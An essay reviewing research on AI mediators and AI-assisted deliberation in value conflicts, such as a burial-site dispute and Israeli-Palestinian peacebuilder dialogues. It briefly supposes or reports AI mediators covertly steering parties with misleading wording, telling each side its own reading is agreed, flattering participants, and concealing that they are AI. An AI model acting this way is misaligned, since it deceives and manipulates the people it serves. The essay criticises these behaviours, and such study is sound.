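People like a proposal less when it comes from their adversary, a tendency known as reactive devaluation. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israel had written. Participants rated the plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Jewish and Arab Israelis rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

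An AI mediator might keep parties from discounting an offer because it came from their adversary, since the AI can propose terms that neither side has to put forward. But parties might also discount an offer because it came from an AI. No published experiment appears to have presented parties to a conflict with the same peace proposal, attributed in some cases to an adversary and in others to an AI.

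Two related studies give conflicting hints about how people respond to AI in these roles. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), pairs from two sides of a conflict were less angry at the other group after a session with an automated mediator, though no more willing to compromise. Believing that the mediator was human made no difference to their attitudes or satisfaction. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain over points in groups of three, with some players labelled as AI although all were human. In mixed groups, the labelled players earned about 18% less, and describing them as a human's delegate did not clearly help. However, this study measured how people treat an AI that bargains for a share, which an AI mediator does not do.

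Removing the adversary's name from a proposal could help with a timetable or a water quota, but it would ruin a symbolic concession. If a mediator's software writes "the developer was wrong" and presents it as a neutral suggestion, nobody has admitted anything. The party making the concession has to do so publicly and in its own name, even though some listeners will like it less as a result.

Three experiments in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* found that people judged a peace proposal less favourable to their side when they read it in a shared foreign language than in their native tongue. AI translation could therefore help each side judge the same offer more fairly, provided that the translations have the same meaning.

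### Open rewording and covert steering

A mediator rewords an offer openly when the party can see what has changed, what agreeing would commit it to, and who wants the new wording. Rewording becomes covert steering when it works only because the party misses one of these things. A community can weigh what it would give up if a mediator says, "You could describe this as postponing your claim, which would leave it intact but stop you from acting on it for thirty years." But if a program calls a ninety-nine-year lease of the community's burial site a "conservation partnership" because people in tests signed more often under that name, it is hiding a transfer the community had refused.

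An "AI" label may not protect people from such steering. The Commonplace (2026), a research digest, summarises two large randomised trials in which conversational AI changed what people did. In one, it tripled the share who chose sponsored products, and simple labels did not remove the effects. Shopping is very different from a dispute over sacred values, and the digest is a secondhand account, but a mediator should not assume that disclosure alone is enough.

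Ambiguous wording is the hardest case, because it often works by letting each side read a sentence differently. Diplomats have long accepted this when both sides have the same text and know that it leaves a question open. But an AI mediator that talks to each party separately could tell each one that its own reading is the agreed meaning. To prevent this, the system can show both parties every version of the text, including translations, with a plain list of what each side must do and which questions the wording leaves open.

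## Running an AI mediation between two parties

In one of the few live tests of an AI mediator, Hale and Gratch (*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered the jersey for a sick nephew, says it is the wrong one and wants a refund, while the seller believes the buyer misread the listing. Each has already posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played every buyer because many human buyers never get angry, and these disputes tend to break down when a seller answers anger with anger. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a novice human mediator recruited online joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

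### How the mediator worked

Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among four goals. On average they gave 39 to avoiding a refund, 30 to getting the buyer's review removed, 16 to keeping their own review up and 15 to receiving an apology. The AI buyer always gave 57 to getting a refund, 16 to getting the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review up and 13 to receiving an apology. Mediators could see both sides' points.

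After each message from the buyer or seller, a small model, GPT-5 mini, read the conversation and rated the need for the mediator to step in on a scale of one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message. The instructions, nearly identical for human and AI mediators, listed five reasons to intervene: rising hostility, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands, or a request from one of the parties.

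Ratings of this kind do detect trouble in customer disputes. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,782 recorded disputes as they unfolded. The ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.16 in those that settled. Of 106 observers who each compared an AI intervention with a novice's, 71 preferred the AI's.

### What the mediator achieved

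Talks ended without agreement in 47.3% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58.0% of those with a human mediator and 54.2% of those with none. Differences this large could easily arise by chance in so few disputes (p = 0.53), so the experiment is not good evidence that either kind of mediator made a settlement more likely.

The AI seemed to calm the sellers. A language model scored the negative emotion in their messages from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.24 just before an AI intervention to 0.18 just after it. People often calm down after an outburst anyway, so as a comparison, GPT-5 mini marked the points in unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, or after human interventions. But the emotion scores are not very reliable. They combine anger, fear and sadness, and when people labelled a sample of 50 messages, their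 ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (r = 0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

The other apparent benefit came from logrolling. Suppose a seller gives 70 points to removing the buyer's review and 10 to each other goal. If the seller pays a full refund and the buyer removes the review, the seller earns 70 points and the buyer 57. Hale and Gratch measured the room for such trades as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. This is zero when both sides divide their points in the same proportions and rises towards one as they care about different things. It is 0.59 for this seller, but only 0.08 for a seller who gives each goal the average number of points.

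When there was more room to trade, pairs with an AI mediator tended to earn more combined points than pairs with a human mediator, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). A walkout counted as zero points for both sides, so the totals reflect both how often pairs reached a deal and how good their deals were.

The AI suggested a trade in 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The humans tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI proposed complete deals, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage. These suggestions may explain the extra points, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

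### Suggesting trades near a sacred value

Suppose the same software mediates between the developer and the community with the burial site. The community says it will not discuss a sale. This refusal looks like a deadlock under the mediator's instructions, and perhaps an unreasonable demand, so the rating goes up and the larger model writes a message. At the rate in the jersey experiment, the parties would read seven or eight trade suggestions for every 20 messages they sent, compared with one or two from a novice human.

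A fifth package may settle a refund dispute, but in a dispute over graves, every package that includes the site is another taboo trade-off, and the mediator would be proposing it just after the community had refused. Hale and Gratch did not test this, since nobody in their study had reason to treat a refund or a review as sacred. The prediction that such proposals do harm comes from surveys in which people read peace deals.

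The scoring could also hide the damage, because a community that left without a deal but kept its graves intact would receive zero points, as if it had lost everything. Points can mislead even when the parties settle. Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, found that people negotiating over values felt worse about the negotiation than people negotiating over utility who had reached the same objective outcome. They also had less respect for the other side as a person of equal worth. An exercise that encouraged a more integrative, problem-solving mindset counteracted this loss of respect.

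Professional mediators are wary of trades for similar reasons. *Between a rock and a hard place* (Illes, 2021) reports interviews with 19 Dutch mediators about conflicts in which values mattered more than resources. One said that people will refuse to yield if they suspect they must negotiate over a value. Others warned against moving to solutions too quickly, and against exploring values for so long that the parties cling to them more.

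Twelve of the 19 cases they described ended, or seemed likely to end, in an agreement on new rules of behaviour. In one, a Dutch family was angry about noise from Russian neighbours, who often had relatives to stay. The Russian family agreed to give notice before visits, and the Dutch family agreed to tell them when the noise became a problem. Neither had to give up its idea of what a good neighbour does. An AI mediator that produces options quickly could help in such cases. For the burial site, it might suggest notice before nearby roadworks, or quiet on days when families visit.

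Some evidence favours a more forceful approach. Three of the Dutch mediators had threatened to end the mediation, and one had threatened the parties with litigation. These tactics tended to work, although research on taboo trade-offs suggests that they should provoke outrage. Illes offers several explanations, including that some of these parties were really arguing about money and using values as cover. Harinck and Druckman's *Values and interests* reports an experiment on value conflicts in which joint outcomes were best when the parties first did an exercise that implicitly led them to think well of each other and then worked with a directive mediator.

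Not every value conflict involves a sacred value, and many people in a value conflict will still trade. That is a reason to limit the ban on trade suggestions to issues that a party has flagged as sacred, and to let the mediator propose inventive solutions freely on the rest.

### When an apology becomes one more scored issue

In the jersey experiment, receiving an apology was worth 13 points to the buyer and about 15 to the average seller. Neither side lost points for giving one. A program that maximised the two sides' combined points would therefore include mutual apologies in every package, since they add about 28 points.

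In one dispute between participants with a human mediator, both sides had accepted a return and a full refund. The seller also wanted an apology, the buyer refused to give one unless the seller admitted a mistake, and the talks collapsed. For the buyer, apologising would have meant conceding the disputed facts, and a score for receiving an apology does not include that concession.

The score is also the same whether the apology is volunteered, demanded or paid for. One package from the AI mediator had the buyer post a brief apology and the seller remove a review and give a 20% store credit. Such a trade may be harmless between a shop and a customer. But if a government recognised a people's claim to its land in return for a discount on water, the recognition would look bought.

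Human mediators can also make the mistake of treating an apology as a substitute for money. *The Role of Apology in Mediation* (Levi, 1997) opens with an employer and a dismissed employee who are $200,000 apart. The mediator tells the employer over lunch that he can get the settlement he wants "by performing one simple but difficult act", which is to apologize. Levi doubts that an apology can replace money so directly, and argues that it helps by easing the hurt that keeps people from settling. If so, an employee who learned that the apology was meant to close a $200,000 gap would probably find little comfort in it.

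It seems better not to assign points to apologies and recognition. The parties can score refunds, dates and water quotas, and discuss the symbolic terms separately.

### When to speak, and what to say across cultures

An intervention rating that works for angry customers may fail when the parties come from different cultures. In *CC-MEDIATION*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models ten-turn conversations in which a cultural conflict broke out between the third and eighth turns. The models had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. They were right between 11% and 36% of the time, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Most of them picked early turns regardless of what the speakers said. Asking them to reason step by step made five of the six less accurate.

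All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better. Fine-tuning three of the smaller models on similar conversations raised their accuracy to between 92% and 98%. However, all the conversations were in English and written by a language model that had been instructed to start a conflict at a chosen turn. The fine-tuned models learned to find that turn, which may not be the moment an experienced mediator would choose in a real dispute.

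Lee and colleagues also tested what the models said. They used a theory with six stages of intercultural sensitivity, from failing to notice cultural differences to being at home in several cultures. They scored each intervention by whether the speaker moved towards the later stages and stayed there. Describing the stages and a suitable response to each to the models raised this score for all six, though for one the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 1.28 to 1.48 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with an average of 1.64 for the benchmark's own model-written interventions.

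Advice of this kind could help a mediator phrase things well, but it is a risky measure of success because it rewards changing a party's attitude. A program might classify "these graves are not for sale" as a defensive remark and try to talk the speaker out of it. Lee and colleagues warn against using the theory to suppress legitimate disagreement.

Sometimes a mediator should simply stay quiet. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, simulated negotiations with several parties, all played by Claude Sonnet 4, and used GPT-4.1 as the mediator. One version of the mediator had simple instructions, and another followed theories of mediation. A language model tracked how far the parties agreed:

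| How the parties behaved | Rise in agreement, no mediator | Simple mediator | Theory-based mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held firm and put their own interests first | 6.8% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Avoided contentious topics and settled easier ones first | 17.5% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Listened and gave way when necessary | 18.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |

Each figure averages 30 simulated conversations, so some of the differences may be noise. Still, parties who set the hardest topic aside made more progress without a mediator. Agreement also fell after some interventions, either because the parties resisted the suggestion or because it brought out an unspoken disagreement. If a community and a developer are making progress on water and roads, an AI mediator has little reason to bring up the burial site.

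The AI mediator's timing is unreliable, so the parties should be able to call on it and to silence it for a while. It can still step in to stop abuse.

### Whose values come first

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. An AI in a mediation could follow the values of the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the host institution or the client who pays, and the paper concludes that any order of priority will fail at least one of them.

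One case involved fights between Central American and Armenian students at a school. A junior mediator slipped into Spanish slang with the Central American students and began to judge their behaviour, and the Armenian students withdrew. An AI that enforced strict neutrality might have warned him in time. But it might also have flagged every friendly word of Spanish, even though the senior mediator had brought him in because he shared the Central American students' background.

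In another case, a woman leaving a violent marriage chose mediation because she wanted to get out quickly, though she knew she might win more in court. An AI that ended the mediation at signs of abuse would have taken away the option she had chosen. Both AI systems are imaginary, and the researchers designed them to expose such problems.

Commercial incentives can also set the order without anyone deciding it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that a supplier paid for each agreement may favour quick settlements and the parties who can decide fastest. One mediator said that after an AI suggested a settlement figure, the talks stuck to that number and stalled.

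In a dispute over a sacred value, an AI mediator should probably put the parties' own refusals first, because the parties have to live with the agreement and their anger can wreck it. The fairness of the process would come second, and the wishes of whoever pays for the mediation would come last. This ranking doesn't resolve a conflict between the parties' sacred values, so the software should leave that choice to them. The operator should publish the ranking before the talks, especially if a government or developer is paying.

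### A procedure for two parties

No published study appears to have tested the following procedure as a whole. Some of the steps have evidence of their own:

| Step | Tested with an AI mediator? | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Meet each party privately before any joint talks | Yes, with 42 students preparing for a dispute between roommates | Studies of human mediators |
| Ask the parties for ideas before suggesting any | No | Studies of human mediators |
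| Propose no trade on a flagged issue without consent | No | Peace-deal surveys and interviews with mediators |
| Leave symbolic terms to people | No | Inference from surveys and historical cases |
| Let either party stop at any time | No | The voluntary nature of mediation |

*Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association. It found that private meetings before a mediation led to more settlements and less conflict afterwards when mediators used them to build trust, but had no effect or made matters worse when mediators used them to win acceptance for a proposal. The first private session should therefore contain no offers. The mediator can explain the process, ask what an agreement must not change, and record the answer in the party's own words.

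An AI mediator can meet both parties at the same time, but it may flatter them. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), students prepared for a dispute over chores, guests and quiet hours, 20 with an AI system and 18 with professional mediators. Trust in the mediator rose in both groups. But students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important afterward (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a human rated them less important (down 0.36). The AI affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the rate for the human mediators.

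When the mediator was told to push back more, the rate fell to 16.8% among another 22 students, though their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. This remedy needs an exception for sacred values, because a mediator can usefully challenge a complaint like "my roommates never clean" but not a refusal like "we will not sell the graves". Bergen and Kraus also told their system not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. In a serious conflict the mediator should say so at the start, because a party that finds out later will have reason to doubt everything it was told.

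Wissler found that asking parties for their own solutions generally led to more settlements, with no reported harm. Mediators' suggestions sometimes helped, but sometimes damaged the parties' relationship or their view of the process. An AI mediator should therefore ask the parties for solutions first, and offer its own packages on ordinary issues only when they run out of ideas.

**Consent before a trade.** Once a party has flagged an issue, the software should leave it out of every package. If the software finds a possible way forward, it can ask the party once, in private, "Would you be willing to hear ideas that concern the site?" It should not hint at a price. If the party refuses, the software should not raise the subject again unless the party does. Agreeing to hear ideas about moving a fence is not consent to hear an offer to buy the land. If the developer asks the software to pass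 on such an offer, it should explain that a sale is excluded and refer the request to a human mediator.

A second model can check each draft against the list of flagged issues before anyone sees it. Bergen and Kraus used such a checker, and in their first study it rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each piece of praise seemed acceptable by itself. A checker for sacred values should therefore also count how often the mediator has returned to the same subject, since ten questions about the graves can add up to pressure even if each one is harmless.

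**Symbolic terms.** The software may detect that both sides want recognition and report this to a human mediator. The party that would make the concession then decides whether to make it and how to word it, and the mediator decides with both sides when to raise it. This keeps a statement of guilt or recognition from first appearing in the software's draft, where the other side could mistake it for an offer.

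The parties also have to accept the person who does this work. One of the Dutch mediators recalled a dispute within a strict religious group where a lawyer who was also a preacher offered to step in. The members replied, "we already have a lawyer and his name is Jesus". An official title, even a religious one, may not earn the parties' trust, so the operator should ask each party before the talks whom it trusts.

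Parties in a real mediation need to be able to leave at any point without giving a reason. In the jersey experiment, they had to exchange eight messages before either could walk away, and walking away cost them their bonus. Those rules suit an experiment but not a real mediation. The software should not try to talk a party out of leaving or pass on what they said in private. If it detects threats or signs of abuse, it should alert a human mediator, who can speak to the person at risk before deciding whether to end the talks. The operator's fee should be the same whether the parties sign or leave.

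## Running an AI-assisted deliberation across a conflict

A mediator between two parties can ask each whether a draft is acceptable. But when a hundred people on several sides write hundreds of statements, someone has to choose which ones everybody will vote on, and the method of choosing can determine whether a sacred issue is included.

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe an AI-assisted deliberation among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The researchers ran it from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 civil society organisations. They think it may be the first study of language models bridging a divide in a high-stakes conflict.

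### Three separate dialogues, then a joint one

The organisers divided the participants into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the others. Each group first held its own dialogue. The first group would have to take part without seeing encouraging results from the others, so given the imbalance of power, the organisers asked the Israeli Jews to go first. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues, and about 120 in the later joint one.

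All four dialogues followed the same steps:

1. Participants answered open questions anonymously on Remesh, an online platform, and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software predicted the missing votes.
2. Software ranked the answers by their support across groups and kept the ones that scored well enough.
3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the distinct ideas in those answers and drafted a short statement of each, keeping the participants' own words where possible.
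4. Native speakers compared the drafts with the original answers, and representatives of all sides revised them until they considered them fair.
5. Participants said how far they agreed with each final statement and ranked the statements. This vote used no AI.

Representatives of both sides also reviewed the questions and results before their release. The language model mainly saved time. Drafting that can take months of talks between stakeholders took a few hours, so the organisers could finish each dialogue in a few weeks and use its results to plan the next.

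The organisers tested ways to instruct the model in Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic. Native speakers compared sets of statements without knowing how the model had produced them, and always preferred those written from instructions and examples in their own language. A team that works in English and translates the output at the end may therefore get statements that participants would notice are worse. During the joint dialogue, Google Translate immediately translated each participant's answers into the other languages. The organisers told participants that no human checked these translations.

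The final vote is a good safeguard against a model that misstates what people think, because participants can reject the statement. It doesn't protect against omissions, because nobody can vote at the fifth step for an answer the software dropped at the second.

### What each side would not do or accept

In the separate dialogues, the organisers asked about two kinds of red line: what participants' own side would not do, and what they would not accept from the other side. Konya and colleagues then looked for matches between the two main groups:

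| What one group would not accept from the other | Related line the other group drew for itself |
|---|---|
| Israeli Jews: harming Israeli citizens | Palestinians: supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews: justifying the October 7 attack | Palestinians: supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews: calling for Israel's destruction | Palestinians: refusing to recognise the Israeli side |
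| Palestinians: calling for forced displacement | Israeli Jews: talk of deporting Palestinians |
| Palestinians: denying the other's existence and the rights of Palestinians | Israeli Jews: depriving Palestinians of human rights |
| Palestinians: supporting the war on Gaza and seeing the Israeli army as moral | Israeli Jews: harming Palestinian civilians |

Some of these matches are close, but the last is loose because an Israeli could condemn harm to civilians and still consider the army moral. Konya and colleagues say only that the paired lines are arguably related. They report that sharing the results helped restore some trust before the joint dialogue. This is plausible, since a promise about one's own conduct has consequences if broken and requires nothing of the other side, but they had no comparison group that entered the joint dialogue without seeing the results.

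After the first dialogue, a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the line against justifying the October 7 attack. Some worried that it would stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. The group agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, and that participants could still explain it, meaning analyse its causes neutrally, without crossing the line. Participants could then begin a difficult point by saying "I won't justify" the act before going on to explain it.

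People worked out this distinction, and a language model could easily lose it when summarizing. Suppose a participant writes that the attack came after years of blockade. A summary that says the blockade "led to" the attack stays within what is permitted, but "was a response to" might sound to some readers like an excuse. A reviewer from each side should check any summary of such a statement before the other participants read it.

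Most of these red lines concern how people behave and speak, so they are conditions for talking and little guide to the terms of a settlement. A Palestinian who would never justify violence may also refuse to give up the right of return, and an Israeli who opposes deportation may refuse to divide Jerusalem. Anyone who uses the method still has to ask what people would refuse to give up in an agreement.

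The exercise would be easy to repeat in the burial site dispute. In separate sessions, the developer might promise never to enter the site without permission, and the community might say it could not accept machines inside the wall. The organiser could then pass on the developer's promise before the two sides meet.

### How max-min ranking chooses statements

The main ranking method in the dialogues was max-min agreement. The software works out what share of each group agrees with a statement and scores the statement by the lowest share. With three groups, the score of a statement s is

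a_min(s) = min{a(s, G₁), a(s, G₂), a(s, G₃)}

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with s. If 95% of one group, 90% of another and 40% of the third agree, the score is 40%. The statement with the highest score comes first, so the method maximises the minimum.

The max-min rule, which scores a statement by its support in the least supportive group, suits a conflict in which the groups differ in size. If 80 Israelis and 20 Palestinians take part, a statement that every Israeli supports and every Palestinian rejects has 80% agreement overall but a max-min score of zero. Recruiting more Israelis would not change the max-min score.

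An invented example shows the drawback. A developer wants to build a factory on an old cemetery. The deliberation includes descendants of the people buried there, nearby farmers, and workers who hope for jobs. The organiser keeps statements that score at least 60%.

| Statement | Descendants | Farmers | Workers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every family in the valley deserves respect and a secure future | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
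| The developer should repair the river road before winter | 88% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| Nobody may build inside the cemetery wall | 99% | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| The developer may move the graves and build there | 3% | 40% | 82% | 3% |

The vaguest statement comes first, and both statements about the cemetery drop out, although the cemetery is the reason for the meeting. The language model then drafts only from the statements that remain, so the participants approve a warm declaration about respect and roads that leaves out the cemetery.

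Max-min ranking correctly rejects the statement about the wall as common ground, since almost two thirds of the workers don't agree with it. Averaging across the groups would be worse, because the statement's 68% average would pass the 60% cut-off and the statement would appear as something the valley had agreed on. But it is a mistake to treat a list of common ground as a description of the dispute, because the list leaves out statements like this one.

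A statement about the disagreement itself could survive the same ranking. Suppose somebody writes, "We disagree about building inside the cemetery wall, and no work should start there until we have settled it." If 92% of the descendants, 85% of the farmers and 71% of the workers agree, it scores 71%, the lowest of the three. A participant or the organiser has to write this statement, because a model that only condenses the popular answers cannot produce it.

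The peacebuilder dialogues used a second method too, because max-min can be too strict when an organiser also divides people by age, gender and religiosity. One small subgroup's low agreement, which the software may have predicted wrongly, is then enough to remove a statement. The second method comes from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds context to posts. It models the vote v of person p on statement s as

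v(s, p) ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

Here μ is how readily people agree in general, i_p is how readily this person agrees, and i_s is the statement's appeal to everyone. The product f_p · f_s is the part of the vote that comes from the person and the statement leaning to the same side. The software looked for statements with a high i_s and an f_s near zero, and kept any statement that passed either test. This could rescue a statement that one age group disliked, but would not rescue the one about the cemetery wall, because support for it depends heavily on which side people are on.

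Konya and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that people on different sides agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones, so a ranking based only on agreement may favour them. They propose measuring how concrete a statement is and combining that with its score. This would help lower the rank of the declaration about respect, but the road repair in the example would gain most, because a statement can be concrete without being about the issue people are fighting over.

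### What the peacebuilders agreed

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. The demands were an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, recognition of both sides' trauma, an international fund to prepare a long-term solution, a place for civil society in peace talks, and a coalition to help rebuild Gaza. The ceasefire and hostage release ranked first by a wide margin.

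Five more statements addressed the people of the region, with at least 84% agreement in every group:

| What the statement asks of everyone | Lowest agreement in any group | Place in participants' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
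| Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |
| Demand an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |

The real result is better than the invented one because it kept a contested issue. Many Israelis reject the demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, yet at least 84% of each group endorsed it. The result also shows why an organiser should collect rankings as well as agreement. The statement about the occupation had the lowest agreement of the five but came second when participants ranked them, with each group counting equally. The organisers would have left it out if they had published only the three statements with the highest max-min scores.

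None of the ten published statements mentions Jerusalem, the refugees' right of return, borders or the holy sites. The closest is the one on self-determination, which people can endorse while disagreeing about all of these issues. A Palestinian who insists on the right of return and an Israeli who insists on an undivided Jerusalem could both have voted for it. The recognition of trauma is a symbolic term, but it would come from world leaders and would not require either side to renounce a claim.

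These issues may still have come up. The joint dialogue covered other topics too, and Konya and colleagues published only the statements meant for outsiders. They withheld the results for each side because someone could use them to stir up division. That is a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the participants avoided Jerusalem, failed to agree on it, or reached an agreement they kept private.

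ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) reports that Jewish Israelis put more weight on changing relationships and addressing trauma, and Palestinians on justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Participants also disagreed about strategy. When asked to choose, 53% preferred to put pressure on leaders and 42% preferred to build public support first. ALLMEP argues that peacebuilders can pursue both, which is probably true of the two strategies. It is harder to claim this about addressing trauma and ending the occupation, because people who want the occupation to end may see a programme about relationships as a way of delaying that.

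The agreement figures also come from a small and unusual sample, since all the participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered. The project had no control group, so nobody knows whether an ordinary meeting with a good human facilitator would have produced the same ten statements. If the three groups in the joint dialogue were equal in size, each had about 40 people, and one person's vote moved a group's figure by 2.5 points, so the difference between 92% and 93% is meaningless. When a statement scored 84%, up to 16% of the group did not agree with it, and those people are the most likely to hold a value that it violates.

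The first demand is now out of date. According to the Palestine-Israel Journal's *Breaking the Impasse, What Should Be Done Now?* (2026), the parties declared a ceasefire in October 2025 and all the hostages returned, but fighting continued and has since killed close to 1,300 Palestinians. ALLMEP's *At UN Security Council, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders call on governments* (2026) reports that in September 2026 peacebuilders were still asking more governments to join an international fund. Nothing suggests that the dialogues led to the ceasefire, which many governments had also been demanding.

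### From peacebuilders to the general public

The red lines would have been much harder to apply to ordinary Israelis and Palestinians. In Tel Aviv University's *The Palestinian-Israeli Pulse, September 2024* (2024), 81% of Palestinians said that suffering under the blockade of Gaza justified what Hamas did on October 7, and 84% of Israeli Jews said that the attack justified Israel's actions in Gaza. Taken literally, the line against justifying October 7 would exclude four out of five Palestinians from a joint dialogue, and the Palestinian line against supporting the war would exclude most Israeli Jews.

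Some of those Palestinians may have meant that the blockade explains the attack, since a survey question doesn't let people make the distinction that the peacebuilders worked out. Many others surely meant what they said. An organiser who recruits from the general public should therefore treat such a line as a rule about what people may say in the joint session. Using it to decide who may join would leave only people who already agree.

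ALLMEP has since extended the project to the public. Its *AI Pulse* page lists studies in April and May 2025 of Israeli views on security and on normal relations with the region, and a larger dialogue with about 500 civil society leaders that June. In September 2025, ALLMEP published a study of the American, Israeli and Palestinian publics. It reported strong support for a regional agreement that includes a Palestinian state, and far less for annexation or prolonged conflict.

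These studies of the public were not joint deliberations. The Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) describes a public phase in Israel, plans for a parallel one with Palestinians, and dialogue across the border as a long-term goal. So only peacebuilders have gone through the full sequence of separate dialogues, joint dialogue and shared vote.

Other polls are less encouraging. Gallup found that majorities in Israel and in the West Bank and East Jerusalem opposed a two-state solution. In July 2026, Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026) put support for negotiations with the Palestinian Authority at 29% among Jewish Israelis and 81% among Arab citizens of Israel.

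The results can all be accurate, because the questions offer different alternatives. In the July 2024 poll by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research and Tel Aviv University, only a minority supported the two-state package, but more than 60% on each side preferred a regional peace based on two states and normal relations to a regional war. People who prefer a regional agreement to annexation or endless fighting may still reject its terms on Jerusalem. If the organizers of a deliberation report that preference as support for a deal, negotiators will find less support than they expected.

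### The Habermas Machine and its critics

The best controlled evidence on AI-written group statements comes from a calmer setting than a conflict. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate.

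People in groups of about five each wrote a private opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. Members ranked those statements and criticised the group's favourite, which the system then revised.

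In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. These mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the AI beats an experienced mediator.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group with four members in favour and one against scored 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups. The average did not change when participants only read one another's opinions.

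The researchers checked whether the system ignored minorities. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This seems generous for most policies. It isn't enough for a sacred value, because a statement can devote more than a proportional share of its words to a person's refusal and still propose what that person refuses. For example, a descendant of the people buried in the cemetery gains nothing from a fair compromise that builds on a third of it.

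The experiment did not identify sacred values and probably involved few of them. Tessler and colleagues vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, which is sensible in research but removes the disputes that matter most here. In a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, opinion shifted on five of nine questions, though some of the evidence was marginal. Opinion did not shift on Brexit, where the researchers expected people to be more entrenched.

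In 2025, political theorists objected to the aim of producing agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design treats a deliberation without agreement as a failure, which leaves no room to conclude that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. He also objects that participants never argue with one another, and that the designers decided which questions were too extreme to ask. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, raises doubts about the nature of machine-generated agreement and about whose moral views it includes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument as a warning that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking.

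Palomo Hernández is right about how the researchers measured success, and he concedes that people could use the tool on questions of their own choosing. One practical answer to the objection to forced agreement is for a system to report that a group "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The cemetery deliberation needed a statement of this kind. The paper does not test the idea, so it is unclear whether people in a bitter conflict would endorse such a statement or whether a model could describe each side's refusal fairly.

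They also worry that asking for the approval of very large groups could produce "short, bland statements", so they propose working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then combine the tables in clusters of ten.

In such a design, seating can determine whether a minority's objection reaches the next stage. If 100 of the residents are descendants and the organiser spreads them evenly, every table has one descendant and nine other people, and all 100 tables may leave the refusal to build on the cemetery out of their statements. If the descendants sit together, ten tables will include it. The separate dialogues of 2024 had the same advantage, because each side could work out what it thought before anyone looked for a compromise.

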